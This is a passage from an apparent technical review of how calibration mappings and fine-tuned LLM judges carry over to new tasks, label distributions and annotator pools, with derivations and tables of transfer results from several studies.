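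The relation between scores and labels can change even when the questions are identical, because a different model may write answers in a style that the judge overrates (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025, *Causal Judge Evaluation*). Landesberg and Narayan fitted a mapping on answers from one version of a chatbot, using labels from GPT-5 instead of people. The mapping stayed right on average for three other versions, but it overestimated a deliberately unhelpful one by 0.31. If the answer counts as part of the item, this looks like covariate shift with a score that isn't sufficient. One remedy is to give the mapping more information, and adding the length of the answer improved their results.

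Being right on average is also a weaker property than calibration. A mapping that is 0.2 too high for half the answers and 0.2 too low for the other half is still right on average.

### Repairing the mapping by reweighting the source

If the developer knows how the mix of items has changed, a repair is possible without any target labels. The method is importance weighting, which gives each source item the weight

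$$w(x) = \frac{P_{\text{tgt}}(x)}{P_{\text{src}}(x)}$$

In the example, refund replies get a weight of $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$ and password replies get $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$. The weighted acceptance rate at a score of 0.8 is then $0.5 \times 1.8 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.54$, which is the correct value for the target.

Afrin and Shihab state the general result for any mapping $g$ and any loss $\ell$, such as the squared error behind the Brier score. With a finite number of possible items, the proof is one line of algebra:

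$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{\text{tgt}}[\ell(g(S),Y)] &= \sum_x P_{\text{tgt}}(x) \sum_y P(y \mid x)\, \ell(g(S(x)),y) \\
&= \sum_x P_{\text{src}}(x)\, w(x) \sum_y P(y \mid x)\, \ell(g(S(x)),y) \\
&= \mathbb{E}_{\text{src}}[w(X)\,\ell(g(S),Y)]
\end{aligned}$$

So among mappings of the same type, the one with the lowest weighted loss on the source also has the lowest loss on the target. The score doesn't have to be sufficient, because the weights are based on the whole item rather than only the score.

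The proof assumes covariate shift, meaning that $P(y \mid x)$ is the same in both settings. It also requires the source to contain every kind of item that occurs in the target. If the target includes complaints in Spanish and the source has none, computing their weight requires dividing by zero. The weights must also be exact, but in practice a developer has to estimate them, usually by training a classifier to tell source items from target items. With equal numbers of each, an item with a 75% predicted probability of coming from the target gets a weight of $0.75/0.25 = 3$. If the classifier separates the two sets perfectly, they have no items in common, so the source lacks the kinds of item that the proof requires. Afrin and Shihab found roughly this on real changes of task.

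To check that weighting works when its assumptions hold, they also built artificial shifts from the scores of 12 judges. In one, 75% of answers scored below the median were correct, compared with 25% of those scored above it. Platt scaling could not fit this pattern because the curves were constrained not to decrease as scores rose. The source had mostly high scores and the target mostly low ones. Platt scaling fitted on the source had a Brier score of 0.324 on the target. Estimated weights lowered it to 0.256, and exact weights gave 0.257. Weighting therefore found about the best curve the constraint allowed, but predicting the true percentages would have given 0.19. Under a milder and more realistic covariate shift, weighting changed almost nothing.

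### When only the label frequencies change

Under label shift, by contrast, the source mapping is always wrong unless the judge is perfect, but the error is simple and predictable. Because the score is computed from the item, keeping $P(X \mid Y)$ fixed also keeps $P(S \mid Y)$ fixed. As Tasche notes, label shift therefore still holds when the item is reduced to a score, whether or not that score is sufficient.

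If $\pi$ is the share of acceptable items, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{r_{\text{tgt}}(s)}{1-r_{\text{tgt}}(s)} = \frac{r_{\text{src}}(s)}{1-r_{\text{src}}(s)} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{tgt}}/(1-\pi_{\text{tgt}})}{\pi_{\text{src}}/(1-\pi_{\text{src}})}$$

Every score's odds change by the same factor. For Platt scaling, that means a new offset $b$ and the same slope $a$.

The strict judge from the earlier example labels 35% of good answers and 10% of bad ones "good". The share of good answers falls from 80% in the source to 30% in the target, so the factor is $(0.3/0.7)/(0.8/0.2) \approx 0.107$. Applying it changes the source probabilities of 93% and 74% to the correct target values of 60% and 24%.

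The developer can estimate the 30% from the judge's labels. In the target, the judge labels 17.5% of the answers "good", and solving $0.175 = 0.35\,\pi + 0.10\,(1-\pi)$ gives $\pi = 0.30$. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, proved that this kind of estimate converges to the right answer even when the predictor is biased or inaccurate. The only requirement on the predictor is that its confusion matrix, the table of how often it gives each label to each true class, is invertible. With two labels, this means the judge must label good and bad answers "good" at different rates.

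If the developer assumes that the shift is a covariate shift and that the judge's label is sufficient, the source probabilities still hold, and the estimated share of good answers is $0.175 \times 0.93 + 0.825 \times 0.74 \approx 0.78$. The assumption is the weak point, because the same unlabelled data imply that either 30% or 78% of the answers are good, depending on which kind of shift the developer assumes.

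Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, argue that label shift realistically describes much judge use, because human-labelled data are expensive and stay fixed while new test data arrive in batches of varying quality, with the same judge and prompt. This is convincing when only the proportions of good and bad answers change, but less so when a new chatbot writes the answers, because its good answers may differ from the old chatbot's in length or style. Lee and colleagues mention such influences and discuss an extension that allows for them.

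In Afrin and Shihab's artificial label shift, the Platt mapping fitted on the source data had a Brier score of 0.233. A correction that estimated the new label frequencies from unlabelled scores lowered it to 0.214, and using the true frequencies lowered it to 0.173. But on real changes of task, the correction with estimated frequencies made the scores worse on average.

### Two checks that can mislead

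Developers often check a judge on new data by measuring how well it ranks items, commonly with AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen acceptable item's score $S^+$ is higher than a randomly chosen unacceptable item's score $S^-$, with ties counting as half. A strictly increasing mapping $g$ leaves AUROC unchanged on any data, because $g(S^+) > g(S^-)$ exactly when $S^+ > S^-$. This result doesn't cover mappings that create ties, such as isotonic regression or most lookup tables.

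This is why a good ranking doesn't show that the probabilities are right. Under label shift, AUROC stays the same because it depends only on how the scores are distributed within each label. The strict judge has an AUROC of 0.625 in both settings, but the mapping's probabilities in the target are 33 and 51 percentage points too high.

Another tempting check compares the share of correct answers in the two settings. Afrin and Shihab call the difference the accuracy gap. (It refers to the accuracy of the answers, not of the judge.) To see what it can show, define the calibration error as the average distance between the probability that a mapping gives and the actual acceptance rate among items with that probability:

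$$\text{CE}(g) = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\,P(Y=1 \mid g(S)) - g(S)\,\big|$$

An average of absolute differences is at least as large as the absolute value of the average difference. So if $\mu$ is the mapping's mean prediction, then $\text{CE}(g) \geq |\pi - \mu|$. Applying this to the target and using the triangle inequality gives

$$\text{CE}_{\text{tgt}}(g) \geq |\pi_{\text{tgt}} - \pi_{\text{src}}| - |\mu_{\text{tgt}} - \mu_{\text{src}}| - |\pi_{\text{src}} - \mu_{\text{src}}|$$

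The last term is zero if the mapping is right on average in the source. A large accuracy gap then means the mapping has failed, unless its mean prediction has moved about as much. For the strict judge, the gap is 0.50 but the mean prediction falls only from 0.80 to 0.78, so the calibration error is at least 0.48. Here it is exactly 0.48, because both probabilities are too high and no errors cancel.

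A small gap proves nothing, as Afrin and Shihab show with a judge that scores half the answers 1/4 and the other half 3/4. The mapping leaves these scores unchanged.

| | Source | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, score 1/4 | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| Accepted, score 3/4 | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| Accepted overall | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy gap | – | 0 | 0 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

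In Target B, people have reversed their labels, as could happen if a new form asks whether an answer needs revision instead of whether it is acceptable. A ranking check would catch a full reversal, but it would miss a smaller change. If people accepted 40% of the low-scoring answers and 60% of the high-scoring ones, the judge would still rank the better group first and the accuracy gap would still be zero, but the calibration error would be 0.15.

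### When people would label the same item differently

Measuring the accuracy gap requires at least some target labels. Afrin and Shihab also prove that without any, no method can guarantee good calibration unless it assumes limits on how people might label the target. For example, suppose all target items are identical and get the same score, and people accept each item with probability 1/4 in one version of the target and 3/4 in the other. The source data and the unlabelled target data are the same in both versions, so any method must return the same probability $q$. Its calibration error is $|q - 1/4|$ in one version and $|q - 3/4|$ in the other. These errors add up to at least 1/2, so at least one of them is 1/4 or more. The best answer is $q = 1/2$, which is off by 1/4 in both versions.

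The 1/4 bound depends on the acceptance probabilities chosen. With probabilities of 0 and 1, the same argument gives an error of at least 1/2. Transfer can still succeed under the theorem, since many targets will resemble the source, but a guarantee requires target labels or an assumption, such as covariate shift, that rules out one of the two versions.

Earlier work on machine learning in general reached similar conclusions. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a 2012 theorem by Ben-David and Urner in which the amount of data needed grows with the number of possible inputs, even when the source and target inputs are similar, although a single labelled target example would be enough to solve the same problem. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) states that adapting to concept shift is impossible without labelled target data.

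The two versions in the proof could be two annotator pools, one strict and one lenient, that rate the same text. A new pool or label definition is a conditional shift because the items can stay the same, which leaves only $P(Y \mid X)$ to change. If $P(Y \mid X)$ also stays the same, the mapping carries over.

Reweighting items can't help when the items are the same, because $P_{\text{tgt}}(x) = P_{\text{src}}(x)$ makes every weight 1 and leaves the mapping unchanged. In Afrin and Shihab's artificial conditional shift, the scores stayed the same and the labels were roughly reversed. The Brier score was about 0.31 with no weights, estimated weights or exact weights.

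In real data, labels can change while the items stay the same. In SummEval, for example, Narayanan's judge agreed far better with the experts' labels than with the crowdworkers'. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) showed 3,000 tweets to annotators randomly assigned to five screen layouts. The tweets and written definitions were the same for every layout, and the groups of annotators differed only by chance, yet the share of hate speech labels ranged from 26.8% to 33.5%. Kern and colleagues call this "researcher-induced concept drift", at least if the layouts produce equally valid labels.

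Some conditional shifts are much easier to repair than others with a few target labels. Tasche discusses the case where the new acceptance probability is an increasing function of the old one, as when the new raters have the same priorities but are stricter about everything. If the score was sufficient in the source, the new mapping is that function applied to the old mapping, so the developer only has to learn that function. The shift is harder to repair when the new raters have different priorities. Narayanan's scores had a correlation of only 0.04 with the crowdworkers' ratings, so even the best such function would probably predict those ratings poorly.

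There is one way to repair a change of pool without new labels, which is to reweight the annotators instead of the items. If a pool consists of groups $k$ with shares $q_k$, then

$$P(Y \mid x, a) = \sum_k q_k\, P(Y \mid x, k)$$

A developer who knows each annotator's group can reweight the labels so that each group's share matches the target population. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) simulated a population split evenly between people who were more and less likely to find tweets offensive. The training data had six labels per tweet from the less sensitive group and three from the more sensitive one. When the more sensitive group's labels were counted twice, a classifier was about as well calibrated for offensive language as one trained on a representative pool. Accuracy, measured by F1, hardly differed between the pools,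 so it would not have revealed the poor calibration. Reweighting didn't help for hate speech, which was rare in the data, over the full set of tweets. It also requires that every group in the target appears in the source and that the groups capture the relevant differences between people.

With a new definition, there is usually no such mixture to adjust. In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026), three language models labelled one text as an assassination under the Global Terrorism Database's definition, but not under a version that counts assassinations only if the target is killed. A developer could tell which of the old labels would change only if the annotators had also recorded whether the target died.

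## Using a fitted mapping on a new task

The theory doesn't determine how often a real change of task makes a mapping less accurate, or by how much. Three research groups have measured this by fitting a mapping on one task and testing it unchanged on others. The changes ranged from new questions under the same criterion to switching from grading code to grading summaries.

### New questions, same criterion

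Van den Burg and colleagues used ROSCOE, a benchmark of human ratings for step-by-step reasoning. In the data they used, the language model GPT-3 answered questions from four datasets. CosmosQA asks about everyday situations, DROP requires counting or arithmetic on facts from a paragraph, ESNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, and GSM8K contains school maths problems. For each judge, they fitted a lookup table on a quarter of the coherency ratings for CosmosQA and applied it to the coherency ratings for the other three. They repeated this ten times, fitting on different items each time. The results table shows percent accuracy.

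| Target | Judge | Raw judge | Mapping from CosmosQA | Mapping from the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Claude-3 Sonnet | 72.7 | 76.6 | 77.6 |
| DROP | Mixtral 8x7B | 34.7 | 66.0 | 77.2 |
| DROP | Llama-3 70B | 67.6 | 75.3 | 75.7 |
| ESNLI | Claude-3 Sonnet | 84.7 | 86.2 | 86.5 |
| ESNLI | Mixtral 8x7B | 39.4 | 78.1 | 89.0 |
| ESNLI | Llama-3 70B | 73.6 | 85.1 | 89.3 |
| GSM8K | Claude-3 Sonnet | 59.7 | 65.1 | 62.1 |
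| GSM8K | Mixtral 8x7B | 47.5 | 51.4 | 60.4 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3 70B | 63.9 | 65.8 | 62.9 |

The transferred mapping beat the raw judge in all nine cases. It raised average accuracy from 60% to 72%. A mapping fitted on the target reached 76%, so transfer kept about three quarters of the gain. Mixtral's results on DROP and ESNLI account for two thirds of the improvement. In the other seven cases, the transferred mapping added about 5 points on average.

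Van den Burg and colleagues call the transferred mappings only slightly worse than task-specific ones, which is fair for Claude-3 and mostly fair for Llama-3, but not for Mixtral. Mixtral did 9 to 11 points worse with the transferred mapping than with the task-specific one on every dataset. On GSM8K, Claude-3 and Llama-3 both did about 3 points better with the transferred mapping, perhaps because the task-specific mapping came from at most 100 items and had noisy counts.

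This was an easy test of transfer, because the criterion and the rating scale stayed the same and one model wrote all the answers. The label frequencies may also have helped. On ESNLI, the three judges' own mappings were 86% to 89% accurate, so they may mostly have returned the majority label, as with SummEval fluency. On CosmosQA itself, accuracy after mapping ranged from 43% to 53%, so at least two of those mappings must have used the judge's labels.

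Coherency was also a favourable criterion to test, because a mapping fitted on the target task itself beat the raw judge in eight of the nine cases. When the judges rated whether reasoning steps were missing, a mapping fitted on the same task lowered accuracy for all three judges on both CosmosQA and DROP. Van den Burg and colleagues did not test whether mappings for that criterion transfer.

### Moving between unrelated tasks

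Afrin and Shihab tested much larger changes. Their eight tasks were school maths (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions (MMLU), finding an answer in a passage (SQuAD), two sets of yes-or-no questions (BoolQ and StrategyQA), questions designed to draw out false answers (TruthfulQA), summaries of message conversations (SAMSum) and programming (HumanEval). A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, answered 40 questions from each. The judges then read the question, a reference answer and the model's answer, and scored the answer's correctness from 0 to 1.

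Eight tasks give each judge 8 × 7 = 56 pairs of source and target. Eight judges with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters make 448 transfers, four judges with 7 to 9 billion add 224, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 adds 56. Afrin and Shihab then repeated the test with the first eight judges, using a second small model's answers to the same questions (Llama-3.2-1B). This added another 448 transfers, for a total of 1,176 across 13 judges.

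The labels come from fixed rules, not from people. A school maths answer counts as correct if its last number matches the solution. A summary counts as correct if enough of its wording matches a reference. A small language model labels the borderline cases, which make up 65% of the summaries. The experiment doesn't test what happens when annotators disagree or change, but the definition of "correct" varies because almost every task has its own rule. The results are good evidence about how a judge's probabilities behave on a new task, but the exact numbers could be quite different with human ratings.

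Afrin and Shihab divided each task's 40 items into sets of 24 and 16. They fitted a source mapping on the source task's 24 items and tested it on the target task's 24. They used the target's other 16 items as a small labelled sample to fit mappings on the target itself. For the eight smaller judges, the table gives the average change in Brier score and the harm rate, which is the share of transfers in which the mapping makes the Brier score on the target worse than the raw judge's.

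| Mapping | Labels for fitting | Change in Brier score | Harm rate | Change, second generator | Harm rate, second generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, one source | 24 | −0.147 | 0.13 | −0.143 | 0.08 |
| Platt, one source | 24 | −0.052 | 0.34 | −0.058 | 0.24 |
| Isotonic, one source | 24 | −0.078 | 0.33 | −0.113 | 0.22 |
| Platt with importance weights | 24 | −0.052 | 0.34 | −0.067 | 0.23 |
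| Platt with label-shift correction | 24 | +0.023 | 0.49 | +0.043 | 0.59 |
| Temperature, all seven other tasks | 168 | −0.163 | 0.17 | −0.152 | 0.09 |
| Temperature, target | 16 | −0.171 | 0.09 | −0.155 | 0.05 |
| Platt, target | 16 | −0.136 | 0.12 | −0.102 | 0.11 |

Temperature scaling seems to transfer very well, but even the mappings that transferred best only made the judges about as good as one that always answers 0.5. Such a judge has a Brier score of 0.25 on any data, because $(0.5 - y)^2$ is 0.25 whether $y$ is 0 or 1. The raw judges averaged 0.414. A temperature from a single unrelated task lowered the average to 0.267, achieving 86% of the improvement that 16 target labels gave, and a temperature pooled over seven tasks lowered it to 0.251.

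The judges were often extremely confident and wrong, and a high temperature reduces the squared error in those cases. Afrin and Shihab replaced a score of 1 with 0.999999, which has log-odds of about 13.8. Dividing by a temperature of 10 gives log-odds of 1.38, or a probability of 0.80. The squared error then falls from 1 to 0.64 if the judge is wrong, and rises only from 0 to 0.04 if it is right. Using this correction on the target requires knowing only that the judge is overconfident there too.

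Platt scaling also has an offset, which can do a lot of harm on a new task. Suppose 90% of the source answers are correct and the judge's scores are uninformative. Platt scaling then gives every answer a probability of 0.9. If only 30% of the target answers are correct, the Brier score is $0.3 \times 0.1^2 + 0.7 \times 0.9^2 = 0.57$, much worse than the raw judges' average. In about a fifth of the source fits, the slope fell below 0.01 and the mapping returned nearly the same probability for every answer. Afrin and Shihab attribute these cases to tasks where almost all or almost none of the few answers used for fitting were correct.

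An offset can also move probabilities across a decision threshold, which a temperature can't do when the threshold is 0.5. A mapping can therefore improve probabilities on average and still lead to worse decisions. When Afrin and Shihab accepted every answer with a probability of at least 0.5, Platt scaling fitted on all the other tasks together cut the share of accepted answers from 74% to 37%, and the penalty they computed for the decisions rose from 0.507 to 0.728.

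#### What 16 target labels were worth

Sixteen labels from the target task gave a better temperature and a lower harm rate than 168 labels from the seven other tasks. The advantage is small compared with the uncertainty, though. The 95% interval for the harm rate is 0.00 to 0.24 with target labels and 0.02 to 0.26 with one source. With only 24 items in a test set, some of the apparent harm and benefit must be chance. The 448 transfers also reuse the same eight judges and eight tasks, so they provide much less evidence than 448 independent transfers would.

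The ranking of the methods is more reliable than any single number. In Afrin and Shihab's tests, the target temperature was the best method or tied for best with all ten ways of dividing the items, and also with two rewordings of the judge's prompt. Platt scaling with the same 16 labels worked less well for the small judges, presumably because 16 labels are too few to estimate the offset accurately.

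Those 16 labels can also help predict whether a transferred mapping will work. Afrin and Shihab compared the raw judge's Brier score on the labelled sample with the mapped judge's score on the test items. A poor raw score predicted a poor mapped score for both sets of answers. The accuracy gap, the difference between the shares of correct answers in source and target, was a much weaker predictor. Its correlation with the change in Brier score under Platt scaling was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55. Computing the gap with labels from the test items would have raised the correlation to 0.44, so reusing test labels in this way can overstate how well the gap predicts the change.

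#### Why importance weighting did nothing

Afrin and Shihab estimated the importance weights with a classifier that compared the words and word pairs of the source and target questions. In the median transfer, the classifier separated the two sets perfectly. A maths problem and a message conversation share little wording, so no source question was much more similar to the target questions than the others.

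The resulting weights were almost equal. One can measure this with the effective sample size, which compares the weighted data to a number of equally weighted items:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

For 24 fitting items, the median was 23.9. Fitting Platt scaling with such weights is practically the same as fitting it without them, and the average Brier score was 0.362 either way. The method had worked on artificial data with the right kind of overlap, so faulty code is an unlikely explanation. Afrin and Shihab leave open whether comparing the questions differently, such as by meaning instead of wording, would reveal more overlap.

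The label-shift correction was the only method that increased the average Brier score, and it did so with both sets of answers. Evidently, these tasks differ in more than their share of correct answers.

#### Different answers and stronger judges

The second generator changed the answers but not the questions, judges or rules. The harm rate of source-fitted Platt scaling fell from 0.34 to 0.24, and the correlation between the accuracy gap and the change in Brier score fell to just 0.09. The target temperature again ranked first. So a harm rate depends on which model wrote the answers, even when the tasks and judges are fixed.

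Stronger judges benefited less from a source mapping. The next table adds the reported changes to the raw averages for the first set of answers.

| Judges | Raw Brier score | Platt, one source | Platt, 16 target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight judges, 1.1 to 7 billion parameters | 0.414 | 0.362 | 0.278 |
| Four judges, 7 to 9 billion parameters | 0.299 | 0.317 | 0.181 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.232 | 0.284 | 0.180 |

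Source-fitted Platt scaling made the Brier score worse in 55% of transfers for the four larger open models, and it worsened the average Brier score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 0.052. The mapped scores still improved from row to row, but the raw scores improved faster. Even a badly placed offset often helps a weak judge because there is so much error to remove. A strong judge has less to gain, and the source's offset can distort probabilities that were already reasonable.

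With 16 target labels, by contrast, Platt scaling helped the stronger judges a great deal. It lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's Brier score by 0.052 and did no harm in any transfer. These judges' scores were already informative but had to be adjusted for each task. This is the most relevant result for current models, but it comes from a single frontier judge, released in September 2025, grading 320 answers by a very small model. Afrin and Shihab call the trend suggestive.

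### Changing the criterion as well

*Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) tested transfer between tasks with human ratings. The method changes the judge's internal activations and is meant to predict how ratings vary among annotators. If two of three experts rate a summary 4 and one rates it 2, the ideal judge assigns a probability of 2/3 to a rating of 4 and 1/3 to a rating of 2.

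The judge first reads the prompt as usual. At one of the model's layers, the method takes the hidden state $h$, the list of numbers with which the model represents what it has read up to the end of the prompt. It then adds a correction:

$$h' = h + \alpha V a(x), \qquad a(x) = W_a\,\phi(x) + b_a$$

The columns of $V$ are the directions, usually eight, in which the hidden state can move. The numbers in $a(x)$ determine how far it moves in each direction for item $x$, and $\alpha$ scales the whole correction. The method computes $a(x)$ from $\phi(x)$, which combines the hidden state with the judge's original preferences among the ratings. The judge's remaining layers then process $h'$ instead of $h$ and return new probabilities for the ratings. Training on human ratings determines $V$, $W_a$ and $b_a$ and leaves the judge's own weights unchanged.

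For ordered scales, Lyu and colleagues measure error with the ranked probability score. On a scale from 1 to $K$, with $F(k)$ as the predicted probability of a rating of $k$ or lower and $y$ as one annotator's rating,

$$\text{RPS} = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \big(F(k) - \mathbf{1}[y \le k]\big)^2$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[y \le k]$ is 1 if the annotator's rating is $k$ or lower and 0 otherwise. If a judge assigns probability 1 to a single rating, the score is the distance between that rating and the annotator's. For example, if the judge's rating is 3 and the annotator's is 5, the score is 2.

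Steering worked well on the tasks that supplied its training labels. Across 11 benchmarks with ordered scales, it raised the average Spearman correlation between mean human ratings and the scores from Qwen2.5-7B, the paper's main judge, from 0.449 to 0.579. A mapping that only rescales one score couldn't have improved the ranking like this.

#### What happened under transfer

Lyu and colleagues tested transfer on the seven benchmarks that use five ordered ratings: the four SummEval criteria, overall quality in Topical-Chat (replies in conversations), FLASK (specific skills in answering instructions) and HelpSteer2 (helpfulness of chatbot responses). They fitted each method on one benchmark, applied it to the other six and averaged the results.

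They compared steering with three other methods, including temperature scaling and LoRA fine-tuning, which trains small matrices added to the model's weights. The remaining one, Dirichlet calibration, works on the judge's probabilities $q$ for the five ratings:

$$q' = \text{softmax}(W \ln q + b)$$

Softmax turns the results into probabilities that add up to 1. With five ratings, $W$ has 25 entries and $b$ has five. Each new probability can depend on all five old ones, and the offsets $b$ can make any rating more or less likely overall.

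| Method | Numbers to fit | Error, fitted on the target | Error, fitted on another benchmark | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw judge | 0 | 1.096 | 1.096 | – |
| Temperature scaling | 1 | about 0.81 | 0.825 | 95% |
| Dirichlet calibration | 30 | 0.489 | 0.732 | 60% |
| Human-Residual Steering | up to 115,000 | 0.473 | 0.850 | 39% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 10.1 million | 0.450 | 0.786 | 48% |

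The 0.81 is temperature scaling's average result on these seven benchmarks in the main experiment, which used three different splits of the data. The last column compares the two reductions in error relative to the raw judge.

Every transferred method beat the raw judge on average. Steering was better than Dirichlet calibration when both were fitted to the target task's own labels, but after transfer it was clearly worse than Dirichlet calibration and slightly worse than scaling with a single temperature. LoRA fine-tuning had the lowest error with target labels and the second lowest after transfer. These results are for one judge with 7 billion parameters, and Lyu and colleagues describe the transfer experiment as preliminary.

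The averages combine very different results for different pairs of criteria. Steering fitted on SummEval fluency had an error of 0.201 on SummEval consistency, almost the same as the 0.199 when fitted on consistency itself. But steering fitted on HelpSteer2 or Topical-Chat made the scores worse on several SummEval criteria.

Fluency and consistency are quite different qualities, since a fluent summary can be full of false statements, but their ratings have a lot in common. The same experts rated the same summaries on both, and about 85% of the ratings on each criterion were 5. The raw judge was far too strict on both, with an error of 1.6 for fluency and 1.1 for consistency. The correction may have transferred so easily between them because giving nearly everything a 5 works well for both. HelpSteer2 and Topical-Chat have other annotators and other kinds of text, so a correction that suits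 them may not suit SummEval.

Using even a modest number of target labels seems to work better than transfer. With 100 training items from the target, Dirichlet calibration had an error of 0.611 on SummEval coherence and 0.557 on FLASK, and steering had errors of 0.576 and 0.566. All four errors are well below the transfer averages, although those averages cover seven benchmarks instead of one. Lyu and colleagues also used several hundred validation items to choose settings, so the total number of labels was higher than 100.

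Even a mapping fitted on the right task can make accurate predictions worse. Lyu and colleagues looked at the quarter of HelpSteer2 items on which the raw judge had the smallest errors, and found that the trained methods increased the error on 71% to 84% of them. Some of this is unavoidable, because items selected for very small errors have little room to improve. But it resembles the Claude Sonnet 4.5 result, where a correction for typical errors worsened predictions that didn't have them.

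### Correcting the judges in a jury

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, combined ten LLM judges, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in a system called Jury-on-Demand. For each judge, a statistical model uses features of the text, such as its length, readability and topic, to predict whether the judge's score will be close to the human one. The system selects the judges with the highest predicted reliability for that item and averages their scores, weighted by that predicted reliability.

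In one experiment, Li and colleagues corrected each judge's scores with isotonic regression, separately for every dataset, before rebuilding the jury. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is roughly the share of item pairs that the jury and the human ratings put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. The correction raised tau from 0.67 to 0.69 for groundedness (how well retrieved documents support an answer), but lowered it from 0.49 to 0.46 for the completeness of summaries. Each correction was fitted and used on the same dataset, so the experiment didn't test transfer. Li and colleagues also created some of the completeness labels artificially, by deleting sentences from reference summaries.

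Isotonic regression can lower tau by creating ties. In an extreme case, it mapped all of GPT-OSS-20B's scores on one of the summary datasets to a single value, leaving no order to compare.

The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash show why one mapping might not fit several datasets. The correction lowered its tau for completeness on each of the three summary datasets, with the largest drop on UniSumEval, from 0.62 to 0.54. But when Li and colleagues pooled the datasets, tau rose from 0.46 to 0.51. Each correction probably shifted the scores to the level of its own dataset's human ratings, which improved comparisons between items from different datasets, while the new ties made comparisons within each dataset less accurate. If so, the same raw score corresponded to different human scores in different datasets, which a single mapping cannot represent.

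Li and colleagues did test transfer for another part of the system, the models that predict which judges are reliable. They held out one dataset at a time from training and measured tau on it.

| Criterion | Dataset left out | Jury-on-Demand | Fixed jury | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of retrieved text | ALCE | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Relevance of retrieved text | HotpotQA | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
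| Relevance of retrieved text | MS MARCO | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Groundedness of summaries | DialSummEval | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Groundedness of summaries | SummEval | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Groundedness of summaries | TL;DR | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Groundedness of summaries | UniSumEval | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

The jury did best on six of the seven datasets and lost to a fixed jury on SummEval. The comparison is demanding because the best single judge is picked separately for each dataset, after the results are known. Choosing judges may transfer more safely than correcting their scores, because the jury's score is an average and stays within the range of its members' scores even if the choice is bad. But tau measures only the order of the items, so these results don't show whether the jury's scores were too high or too low on the new datasets.

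### Do simpler mappings transfer better?

In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, the simplest mapping, temperature scaling, kept the largest share of its gain on a new benchmark, about 95%. Dirichlet calibration kept 60%, and the two methods that change the model's computation kept less than half. But temperature scaling's gain was small to begin with, and Dirichlet calibration still had the lower error on the new benchmark.

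The number of parameters doesn't explain the rest of the results. LoRA fine-tuning fits about 88 times as many parameters as steering and transferred better. Isotonic regression is more flexible than Platt scaling, yet in Afrin and Shihab's experiment it lowered the average Brier score more and had about the same harm rate.

A better explanation is that a mapping transfers if the errors it corrects also occur on the target task. A temperature corrects overconfidence, which the smaller judges apparently showed on most tasks. An offset corrects the gap between the judge's average score and the average label, and that gap depends on how many good answers the source task contains and how strict its labels are. Steering and fine-tuning can also learn what particular annotators look for in a particular kind of text, which may be useless or harmful elsewhere.

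This explains why offsets hurt in one experiment and helped in the other. Afrin and Shihab's tasks apparently had very different shares of correct answers, so an offset from one task was often wrong for the next. In Lyu and colleagues' test, four of the seven benchmarks were SummEval criteria, for which the same experts rated the same summaries. Twelve of the 42 source-target pairs were therefore within SummEval, where an offset is more likely to carry over.

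The effect of a very high temperature also depends on the number of ratings. With two labels, it gives each a probability of 0.5 and a Brier score of 0.25, which is tolerable for a bad judge. With five ratings, it gives each a probability of 0.2. If the annotator gives a 5, the ranked probability score is then $0.2^2 + 0.4^2 + 0.6^2 + 0.8^2 = 1.2$, which is worse than the score for predicting a 4 with certainty. On SummEval fluency, where most ratings are 5, temperature scaling fitted on the target itself reduced the error only from 1.62 to 1.09, while Dirichlet calibration reduced it to 0.25.

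When no target labels are available, a temperature is therefore a reasonable choice for an overconfident judge that returns the probability of a yes-or-no label. It is much less useful for a judge that is too strict on a five-point scale, because the main error there is that the scores are too low overall. Correcting that error requires an offset, and target labels are needed to check whether the offset fitted on the source is still right.

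## Using a fine-tuned judge on new questions, formats and models

Unlike a mapping, which uses only the judge's score, fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so anything in the text can affect the result. In the simplest version, supervised fine-tuning, a developer collects prompts $x_i$, each with a question and one or more answers, and the outputs $y_i$ that the judge should give. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to minimize

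$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Fine-tuning makes the desired outputs more probable, using any features of the prompt that help predict them. These include the quality of the answers, but also the kind of question, the layout of the prompt and the writing patterns of the models that produced the answers. Suppose most bad answers in the training data come from a small model that often stops mid-sentence. A judge can then score well by spotting unfinished sentences, but it will fail once a better model writes wrong answers that are complete and fluent.

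Light mappings also depend on which model wrote the answers, since harm rates differed between Afrin and Shihab's two generators. A fine-tuned judge can pick up this dependence in many more ways.

### JudgeLM and the first cross-tests

*JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) fine-tuned Vicuna, an open chatbot model, in sizes from 7 to 33 billion parameters. To create the training data, GPT-4 scored pairs of answers from 11 open models to about 100,000 questions and explained its scores. Before fine-tuning, the 13-billion-parameter version failed to return a pair of scores for 77% of the test questions. Afterwards it never failed, so the training taught it the output format as well as how to judge.

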